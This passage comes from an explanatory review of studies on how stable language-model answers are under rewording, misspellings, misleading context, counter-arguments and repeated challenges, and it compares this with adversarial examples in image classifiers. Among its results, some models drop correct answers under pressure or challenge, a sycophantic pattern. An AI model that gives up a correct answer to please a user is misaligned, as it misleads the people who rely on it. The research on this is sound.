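| Qwen3-14B | about 1,980 | 2 | 15 | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | about 2,030 | 4 | 5 | 0.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | about 1,570 | 32 | 65 | 4.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | about 1,910 | 2 | 17 | 0.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | about 1,980 | 4 | 12 | 0.6% |

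These groups still include answers with moderate margins. But even if every flip in the last two columns had been in the quarter of answers with the widest margins, fewer than 3% of that quarter would have flipped under heavy edits in five of the six models. For Gemma-3-4B, the upper bound is 12%, but the true figure must be lower because many of its remaining flips were in the second-lowest quarter.

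The X-ray results support the same conclusion. When Sadanandan and Behzadan kept only the most certain 21% of answers, 1.6% of those answers flipped, with about five chances to flip per question.

Neither result rules out flips from very wide margins. A plain paraphrase of a question about fluid around the lungs moved one model from a margin of 8.75 logits in favour of "yes" to a narrow "no". Averaging over option orders also changed some of Llama-30B's high-confidence answers. A low flip rate under misspelling is therefore weak evidence that answers will survive a new option order, which can move margins much further.

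### An answer can hold while its probability falls

Mishra and colleagues built their benchmark to measure changes in probability under edits that provably do not change the answer. It has 155 families of physics problems, each with four versions that differ in a single detail. They write the formula first and then the text. For the kinetic energy problem described earlier, the formula is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$. Algebra software solves it for the answer and checks that the irrelevant detail, the laboratory's floor area, does not appear in the solution. The four prompts differ only in the floor area they give. This is a stronger guarantee than having a language model judge whether two wordings are equivalent.

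In 35 families, the detail is an irrelevant quantity, such as the floor area. In 105, it has the same units as the answer but belongs to a separate object, such as the torque on a wrench in the next workshop. In the other 15, it restates a relevant quantity in different units, such as 200 W as 0.2 kW, and the software checks that these conversions are exact.

The *sensitivity* of a family is the largest fall in the log-probability of the correct answer $y^*$, compared with the first version $x_0$:

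$$S = \max_{j=1,2,3}\left[\log p(y^* \mid x_0) - \log p(y^* \mid x_j)\right].$$

Mishra and colleagues call a family sensitive if $S$ is at least 0.5, meaning the probability fell by a factor of about 1.65 or more. Of the 140 families, 70 were sensitive for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 32 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including 25 that were sensitive for both. Sensitivity therefore depended heavily on the model as well as the problem.

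Some of the largest falls in the correct answer's log-probability occurred when the irrelevant number was close or equal to the answer. In one problem, the correct torque is 6.928 N·m, and changing the torque of a second, irrelevant wrench from 3.5 to 6.9 lowered the log-probability by 10. In another, the correct force is 18 N, and the largest fall occurred when a nearby wall's temperature was 18 °C. Across 100 families, however, closeness to the answer had a correlation of only 0.07 with sensitivity, so it doesn't explain most of the variation.

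The measure tracks the correct answer, which Qwen may never have favoured, so these results don't show that half of Qwen's confident answers lost their confidence. In the torque problem, for example, Qwen gave four wrong answers (13.86, 6.84, 8 and 8). The correct answer started with a log-probability of −45.5, and its probability was practically zero both before and after the change.

The measure also scores only one exact string. In the kinetic energy problem, the log-probability fell by 1.03, so the string's probability in the last version was at most 36%, though the model still answered 36.0 J. Some of the lost probability may have gone to other ways of writing the same answer, such as "36 J", and that part of the fall would not reflect lower confidence in the value. The score is also the largest of three falls, so ordinary variation in either direction tends to make it positive.

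### Predicting which probabilities will fall

Mishra and colleagues also tested whether they could identify sensitive families from the model's hidden states before it answered. They trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt and compared it with a classifier that used only the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe trained to predict correctness | 0.766 |
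| Hidden-state probe trained to predict sensitivity | 0.760 |
| Entropy of the next token | 0.727 |
| Comparing the outputs of two versions | 0.668 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.537 |

The sensitivity probe's lead over entropy is 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so the experiment does not show that hidden states predict sensitivity better. The comparison also slightly favours the probe, because the researchers chose the best of 28 layers and did not adjust the interval for that choice. If a monitor wrongly flagged 10% of the stable families, entropy would miss 64% of the sensitive ones and the probe would miss 71%, so neither is accurate enough to use alone.

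Entropy may predict sensitivity partly because of how the label is defined, since the same logit shift changes an uncertain answer's probability more. With two options, losing 1 logit lowers the log-probability of an answer at 50% by 0.62, which is enough to count as sensitive, but lowers that of an answer at 95% by only 0.08.

Some evidence suggests that sensitivity can change without a change in ability. Mishra and colleagues disabled four of Qwen's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. On 20 strongly sensitive families, this removed the falls in probability and in many cases reversed them, while accuracy on 40 other families stayed at about 70%. One head produced nearly all the effect. The same procedure had no reliable effect in the other two models they tested. At least in Qwen, a family's sensitivity seems to depend partly on a specific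 mechanism that lets the irrelevant number influence the answer, and this mechanism could not be detected from the decision margin alone.

### Misleading context

*Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had answered correctly in all 30 sampled responses. Adding misleading context lowered accuracy on those questions from 100% to 33.8%. In the paper's example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until it saw other AI agents agree on Jacob Palis.

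The model initially answered every question correctly, so the fall in accuracy is close to a flip rate. But these changes are not answer flips in the sense used so far, because the context suggests a particular wrong answer, while a paraphrase is supposed to add no information.

The main experiments used four models and milder interference. In the peer tests, the model read a conversation among other agents before answering. In the source tests, it read a passage attributed to a source such as a friend, a blog or an academic paper. Some contexts stated the wrong answer. Others contained only true statements about a plausible wrong answer, such as facts about Leibniz before a question whose answer is Newton.

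Xu and colleagues predicted that a fact would be more secure if the model also knew related facts. Each question came with about eight related ones, and they scored the fact as

$$S_{\text{NCB}} = \hat{p}(\text{target}) \times \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\hat{p}_i\right)^{1/m},$$

where $\hat{p}(\text{target})$ is the share of samples that answered the main question correctly and $\hat{p}_i$ is the share for related question $i$. The second factor is a geometric mean, so one related question that the model always gets wrong reduces the score to zero. The table compares the 35% of facts with the lowest scores and the 35% with the highest. The model had answered all of the main questions consistently and correctly beforehand, and the figures show its accuracy after a single piece of interference.

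| Model | Peers, low score | Peers, high score | Sources, low score | Sources, high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 74% | 84% | 79% | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 71% | 82% | 75% | 85% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 77% | 88% | 78% | 87% |
| OLMo-2-32B-Instruct | 71% | 81% | 80% | 88% |

The model lost 11% to 19% of its accuracy even on the better-supported facts, a far larger loss than French misspellings caused on wide-margin answers. As the number of contradicting agents grew, accuracy fell from 76% to 60% on the low-score facts and from 90% to 80% on the high-score ones. A single agent that gave the right answer among many that gave the wrong one made the model noticeably more accurate. Asking the model to reconsider its response also helped in nearly every setting, while step-by-step reasoning sometimes made the losses worse.

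Xu and colleagues conclude that confidence in a single question is superficial. However, they measured confidence by agreement among samples, which cannot distinguish a fairly wide margin from an enormous one. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 90% and its only rival 10%. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which sharpens these probabilities to about 96% and 4%. The first answer would then appear in all 30 samples 28% of the time, although its margin is only 2.2 logits.

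The 995 facts could therefore have a wide range of margins. Answers for the low-scoring facts may have changed more often because their margins were narrower, which 30 identical answers would not reveal, or because the context had a larger effect on them. Measuring logit margins for the same facts would help distinguish these explanations.

### Counter-arguments

*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest flip rates. The researchers first had a model write an argument of one, three, five or ten sentences for a wrong option on an MMLU question. In a new session, the model answered the question normally. If it was right, the researchers showed it the argument, introduced as reasoning that "supports another choice as correct", and asked again. They used 2,052 questions, turned off random sampling and disabled reasoning. In a second condition, they told the model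 that it had written the argument in an earlier session.

| Model | Flips, one sentence | Flips, ten sentences | Average over all lengths | Average, argument attributed to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.1% | 96.8% | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.6% | 79.3% | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.4% | 71.9% | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.3% | 45.8% | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 25.1% | 21.3% | 23.4% | 30.4% |
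| Gemma-4-26B | 23.4% | 20.7% | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 19.1% | 15.7% | 17.5% | 20.3% |

The flip rate covers all initially correct answers, regardless of confidence or margin, so it does not directly test whether confident answers are stable. Only 2.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's initially correct answers stayed correct. Even if all of those that did were in the quarter with the widest margins, about 89% of that quarter must have flipped. The other models' flip rates leave open the possibility that their widest-margin answers rarely flipped.

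An argument, unlike a rewording, favors a particular rival answer. In the shift model from the second section, a harmless edit has an average shift $\mu$ near zero, and an answer with a 3-logit margin flips about 0.1% of the time when $\sigma = 1$. If an argument has an average effect of −4 logits, the same answer flips 84% of the time, while an answer with a 6-logit margin flips only 2% of the time. A wider margin therefore still helps, but a margin large enough for paraphrases may be much too small for arguments.

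Changing an answer after reading an argument can also be reasonable. Suppose a model gives A 85% and B 15%, and estimates that a new argument is ten times as likely to exist if B is right as if A is. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A should fall to 36%. If the model had started at 95% for A, the same argument should leave A ahead, at 66%. The arguments here were deliberately wrong, but the challenged model had no information about how the researchers had obtained them.

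Still, the quality of the argument cannot explain all of the flips. Ten-sentence arguments were barely more effective than one-sentence arguments on average (50.2% against 48.4%), although the two smaller Qwen models flipped more often with longer arguments. Attributing the same argument to the model itself raised Qwen3.5-4B's flip rate by 18.7 percentage points. Nikeghbal and colleagues designed the experiment to exclude social pressure, but the sentence that introduces the argument implies that the first answer was wrong, which may cause some of the flips.

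Such hints can lower accuracy even when they contain no argument. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) gave mathematics questions to Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older model, then wrote "Think again" nine times in a row. Accuracy fell from 40.7% to a low of 30.1%. When they instead repeated each of 500 questions, accuracy changed by at most 2.8 points.

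He and colleagues also combined the challenges, such as "Are you sure?", with a reworded question. They estimated that the combination lowered the model's long-run accuracy by 4.0 points on average, compared with 12.0 for the challenges alone, and concluded that the model coped better with rewording. But both conditions included a challenge, so neither measures the effect of rewording alone. Restating the question may have given the model something to work on besides the challenge.

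The sycophancy study in the first section found that pressure has its largest effect on answers near the decision boundary but also flips many answers far from it.

### Confident errors

Wide margins keep wrong answers stable as well as right ones. Yu and colleagues found that misspelling the questions barely changed how often each model was wrong with at least 80% confidence.

| Model | Wrong at 80%+ confidence, original | Light edits | Heavy edits | Confident errors that kept the same wrong answer under heavy edits |
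|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.7% | 7.7% | 8.0% | at least 68% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.1% | 7.8% | 7.9% | at least 72% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.5% | at least 24% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 24.6% | 24.3% | 23.3% | at least 75% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 17.7% | 18.0% | 18.0% | at least 82% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 16.6% | 16.9% | 16.9% | at least 84% |

A steady rate does not prove that the same errors persisted, because some could disappear while others took their place. The last column therefore gives a lower limit, calculated from the published flip counts, on the confident errors that kept the same answer. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, made about 559 confident errors on the original questions. Heavy misspelling changed only about 90 of its wrong answers, including unconfident ones, so at least about 469 of the confident errors kept the same answer. The true number is probably higher, since flips tend to occur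 where margins are narrow. For Qwen3-32B, which made few confident errors, the limit is too low to be informative.

Which answers count as confident at the 80% threshold depends on calibration. Scaling by Gemma-3-27B's fitted temperature of 2.38 would lower 80% confidence on a two-option question to 64%. Many of the model's errors would then no longer count as confident, although they would be just as stable.

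Because of errors like these, agreement across wordings does not show that an answer is correct. In the torque problem from Mishra and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B answered 8 N·m in all four versions. This is the lever's length multiplied by the force, which suggests that the model left out the angle between them. Changing the number on the other wrench could not expose this mistake, although changing the angle might.

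Instability can improve accuracy when most initial answers are wrong. GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10% on the multiple-choice questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and repeated challenges raised its accuracy by roughly 2 percentage points. He et al. suggest that the model was partly switching at random, which helps when few of the answers it could switch away from are right.

### When confidence is a good sign of stability

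Confidence predicts stability best when it is measured from the answer's own logits, the model has not reasoned toward that answer beforehand, and the edit to the prompt is small and favours no option. Under those conditions, most wide-margin answers stay the same. Agreement among 30 samples is weaker evidence because it cannot distinguish moderately wide margains from very wide ones. A flip rate measured on paraphrases no longer applies once the prompt contains a rival answer or a challenge. None of these measures can establish that a stable answer is correct.

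A developer who measures flip rates on reworded questions, as the previous section suggested, needs a fairly large sample of confident answers. Even if none of 100 answers flips, the true rate could be as high as 3% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 answers without a flip.

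## How far does the comparison with adversarial examples hold?

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where changes too small for a person to notice can overturn very confident predictions. The near-tie explanation, by contrast, implies that confident answers should be hard to flip. In a simple classifier, this explanation is compatible with those results because an attacker searches for the most damaging change, while someone who rewords a question usually doesn't.

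The standard case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They changed every pixel value in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The photograph looked the same to a person, but the classifier GoogLeNet gave it a different label.

### Many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that an attacker can change each number by at most $\varepsilon$. The most damaging choice is to move every number by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the score. The score then falls by

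$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, a\, n,$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $a$ is the average size of a weight. No single input changes by more than $\varepsilon$, but the total effect grows with the number of inputs.

For example, take a classifier with 1,000 inputs and two labels, whose score is the logit margin and whose weights are all either 0.1 or −0.1. If each input moves by 0.05 in the worst direction, the margin falls by $0.05 \times 0.1 \times 1{,}000 = 5$ logits. If each input moves by 0.05 up or down at random, most of the effects cancel, and the margin shift has a standard deviation of only $0.05 \times 0.1 \times \sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 0.16$ logits.

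| Logit margin | Confidence | Random directions | Worst directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | Flips 26% of the time | Flips |
| 1 | 73% | Practically never flips | Flips |
| 3 | 95% | Practically never flips | Flips |
| 6 | 99.8% | Practically never flips | Holds, with 1 logit left |

Both columns use the same classifier and the same size of change. Random changes put only the near-tied answer at risk of flipping, but the worst change flips even the 95% answer and gives the other label 88%.

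The worst shift here is about 32 times the typical one, or roughly the square root of 1,000 times. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) cites a proof that this ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs in linear classifiers.

Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar contrast in a neural network that reads handwritten digits. It misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training the network on images with random noise left the error rate between 86% and 90%, while training it on adversarial examples reduced the rate to 17.9%.

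The linear account assumes that a network behaves almost linearly around each image, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path to an adversarial image crossed many linear regions. The account also doesn't explain why a network would give weight to patterns that people can't see.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks use these patterns because they help to predict the right label. A *feature* $f$ is any number computed from the input $x$, and the correct label $y$ is either +1 or −1. A feature is *useful* if it tends to agree with the label:

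$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0.$$

It is *robustly useful* if it still agrees on average after an attacker makes the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0.$$

A *non-robust feature* helps predict the label on ordinary inputs but not on inputs an attacker has altered. Suppose one feature has an average agreement of 0.8 with the label and another 0.2, and an attacker can lower either by 0.5. The first would still point to the right label, at 0.3, but the second would point to the wrong one, at −0.3. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so it does not penalize using the second feature.

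In their first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated image until a network trained to resist attacks represented the two almost identically, then gave the adjusted image the training image's label. They trained a new classifier on the adjusted images in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the process with a standard network in place of the attack-resistant one. The table shows accuracy on the normal test images, with and without a small attack.

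| Training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on original images | 95.3% | 4.5% |
| Training to resist attacks | 90.8% | 82.5% |
| Ordinary training on images from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary training on images from the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% |

Changing only the training images produced a much more robust classifier, so the data contribute to the vulnerability.

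The second experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to learn from. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a chosen class, then labelled it with that class. An image that still looked like a dog to a person might therefore be labelled "cat". A new classifier trained only on these images scored 63.3% on the normal CIFAR-10 test images when the chosen classes were random, and 43.7% when every class was relabelled as the next one in the list. Guessing would score 10%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, the scores were 87.9% and 64.4%.

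### Objections and replies

Several researchers tested these conclusions in the journal *Distill*. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the altered images also contained traces of robust features. He confirmed some leakage by training a simple classifier, restricted to robust features, on the randomly relabelled images, where it scored 23.5%, above chance. The same classifier scored 6.8%, below chance, after training on the images with shifted labels. The shifted-label experiment is therefore the stronger evidence, and Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had designed it partly to exclude this problem.

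Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the new classifier was learning from the old one's errors. Wallace labelled unaltered images with a partly trained network's wrong predictions and trained a second network on only those images. The second network scored 49.7% on the normal test, so a classifier can learn from wrong labels without adversarial changes. The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that the errors themselves carry useful features. For example, if a network mistakes a horse on grass for a frog, the wrong label may still teach another network that frogs often appear against green backgrounds.

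The most important objection is that not all adversarial examples come from useful non-robust features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others. They transferred to a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard method. Training on them in a version of the second experiment gave 2.5% accuracy on the normal test, compared with 23.7% for standard adversarial examples. Nakkiran also showed that a network could become vulnerable by memorising mislabelled training images, even when the task had no fragile patterns to exploit. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that some adversarial examples are bugs, and said they had claimed only that useful non-robust features cause some of the vulnerability.

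Researchers still don't agree on what causes adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that the cause may be *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. This interference is small on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make many small effects add up. In toy networks, increasing superposition generally made attacks more effective, and training against attacks reduced superposition. The evidence from a real image classifier is less direct, because Gorton and Lewis could not measure or control superposition there.

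### Distance to the boundary carries over

For an image, the adversarial distance is the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction. In a linear classifier, this distance equals the margin divided by the sensitivity of the score to the input. The same kind of ratio determines how stable an answer is under rewording.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use this to connect attacks with random errors. If noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel value causes errors at a rate $\mu$, then in a linear classifier the nearest error is at a distance

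$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses the normal probability function $\Phi$. (Here $\mu$ is an error rate, not an average shift.) This is the flip formula from the shift model, solved for the distance instead of the flip rate.

For a linear model with $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1% under noise, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far. A model can therefore be right on 99% of noisy copies and still have an error very close to the original. Neural networks are not linear, but Ford and colleagues found that for most images they tested, the nearest adversarial example was roughly as far away as the model's error rate under noise predicts.

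For language models, this means that even if paraphrasing rarely flips an answer, a much smaller internal change could still flip it. The prefixes that Chen optimised to cause errors are one example of a targeted change.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, compared adversarial distance with confidence on three image benchmarks. They sorted the test images into ten equal groups, from the easiest to the hardest to attack. Confidence and accuracy were lower for the easily attacked images, as one would expect near a decision boundary. But confidence was higher than accuracy in every group, and calibration was generally worst for the easily attacked images, although the most easily attacked group on ImageNet was relatively well calibrated. Confidence may therefore make some fragile predictions look safer than they are.

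When Qin and colleagues trained the same kind of network five times, the probabilities for the easily attacked images also varied more between runs. Part of this link is expected, because probabilities near 50% change most easily.

### Ordinary edits are not attacks

A person who paraphrases a question usually doesn't know which wording would flip the answer. Trying many wordings and keeping the worst is closer to an attack, but still much weaker than calculating the worst change. In the linear example, the worst of 1,000 random changes typically lowers the margin by about 0.5 logits, while the calculated change lowers it by 5.

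Results for the worst prompt therefore fall between typical and adversarial performance. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that the gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat reached 45 points, with a worst score of 9.4%. A user who picked one of those prompts at random would usually see a smaller loss. Some benchmarks also use "adversarial" for simulated typing errors, which can be confusing. The comparison here depends on whether someone chose the edit for its effect on the model.

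Random edits can still push in a consistent direction. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) studied random prompt changes that preserve meaning and found that a systematic shift in the outputs of a network's components is a crucial factor in robustness. If such a shift reaches the answer logits, it acts like a nonzero average shift in the shift model. Zhou and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model to remove the shift can make it more robust, though not under all conditions.

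Text also can't be changed in tiny steps the way images can. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) points out that readers can see any changed word or character, so researchers instead try to limit the change in meaning. Attacks on text are still possible under this looser standard. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), people judged the altered texts to be grammatical and similar in meaning to the originals. But a paraphrase has no clear equivalent of $\varepsilon$, and replacing a single word can greatly change a model's internal state. The calculation with 1,000 tiny changes therefore does not apply directly to rewording.

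The two kinds of error also tend to differ in confidence. Attacks on images often produce very confident wrong answers. If a paraphrase shifts the margin only slightly, any flip should leave the new answer barely ahead. Measuring the margin before and after a flip would help show which pattern an edit follows.

### Do non-robust features compete with the margin explanation?

Decision margins and non-robust features mostly do not conflict as explanations, because they explain different things. An answer's margin helps predict whether it will flip under a shift of a given size. Non-robust features could explain why an edit that preserves meaning changes the margin at all, and why some edits change it so much.

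Suppose that a logit margin $m$ has two parts, $m_R$ from robust features and $m_N$ from non-robust ones. A rewording leaves the first part alone and completely reverses the second, so the new margin is

$$m_R - m_N = m - 2m_N.$$

The answer flips if the non-robust part is more than half of the original margin. An answer with a 3-logit margin, of which 2.5 logits are non-robust, ends up 2 logits behind. An answer with a 1-logit margin based only on robust features keeps that margin, so it is more stable even though the model was less confident in it.

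If many confident answers depended on features that ordinary edits reverse, a wide margin would be a poor guide to whether an answer is stable. In the French benchmark, most wide-margin answers stayed the same despite misspellings, which suggests that misspellings rarely reverse such features. Other edits could reverse different features.

Some known biases in language models look like non-robust features but may not be. A preference for option A can flip an answer, but it counts as a useful feature only if A is more often correct in the data. The pattern that made MedGemma-4B tend to answer "no" to formally worded questions would qualify if "no" was the more common answer to such questions in its training data, but finding the pattern inside the model does not show that it was.

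Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer between models because different networks learn similar non-robust features. But when Zhang and colleagues added meaningless text to questions, the changes in accuracy were uncorrelated across language models. This result looks more like the bugs Nakkiran describes than like shared features. It is weak evidence about paraphrases, though, because random letter strings may not contain any pattern that predicts an answer.

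For language models, the link to non-robust features remains an analogy. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists reliance on spurious correlations instead of robust features as one source of brittleness, but does not test this proposed cause. The study by Zhou and colleagues is closer to a test, but a systematic shift could occur with or without non-robust features. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no direct test, though one may exist.

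Such a test could adapt the second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. Researchers would reword questions without changing their meaning until a model chose a particular wrong answer, then train a new model on the reworded questions with those wrong answers as labels. If the new model did better than chance on normal questions, the rewordings would probably contain patterns that help predict correct answers. They would also need Wallace's control, with unaltered questions and another model's mistakes as labels, to check that the new model was learning from the rewordings and not only from the errors.
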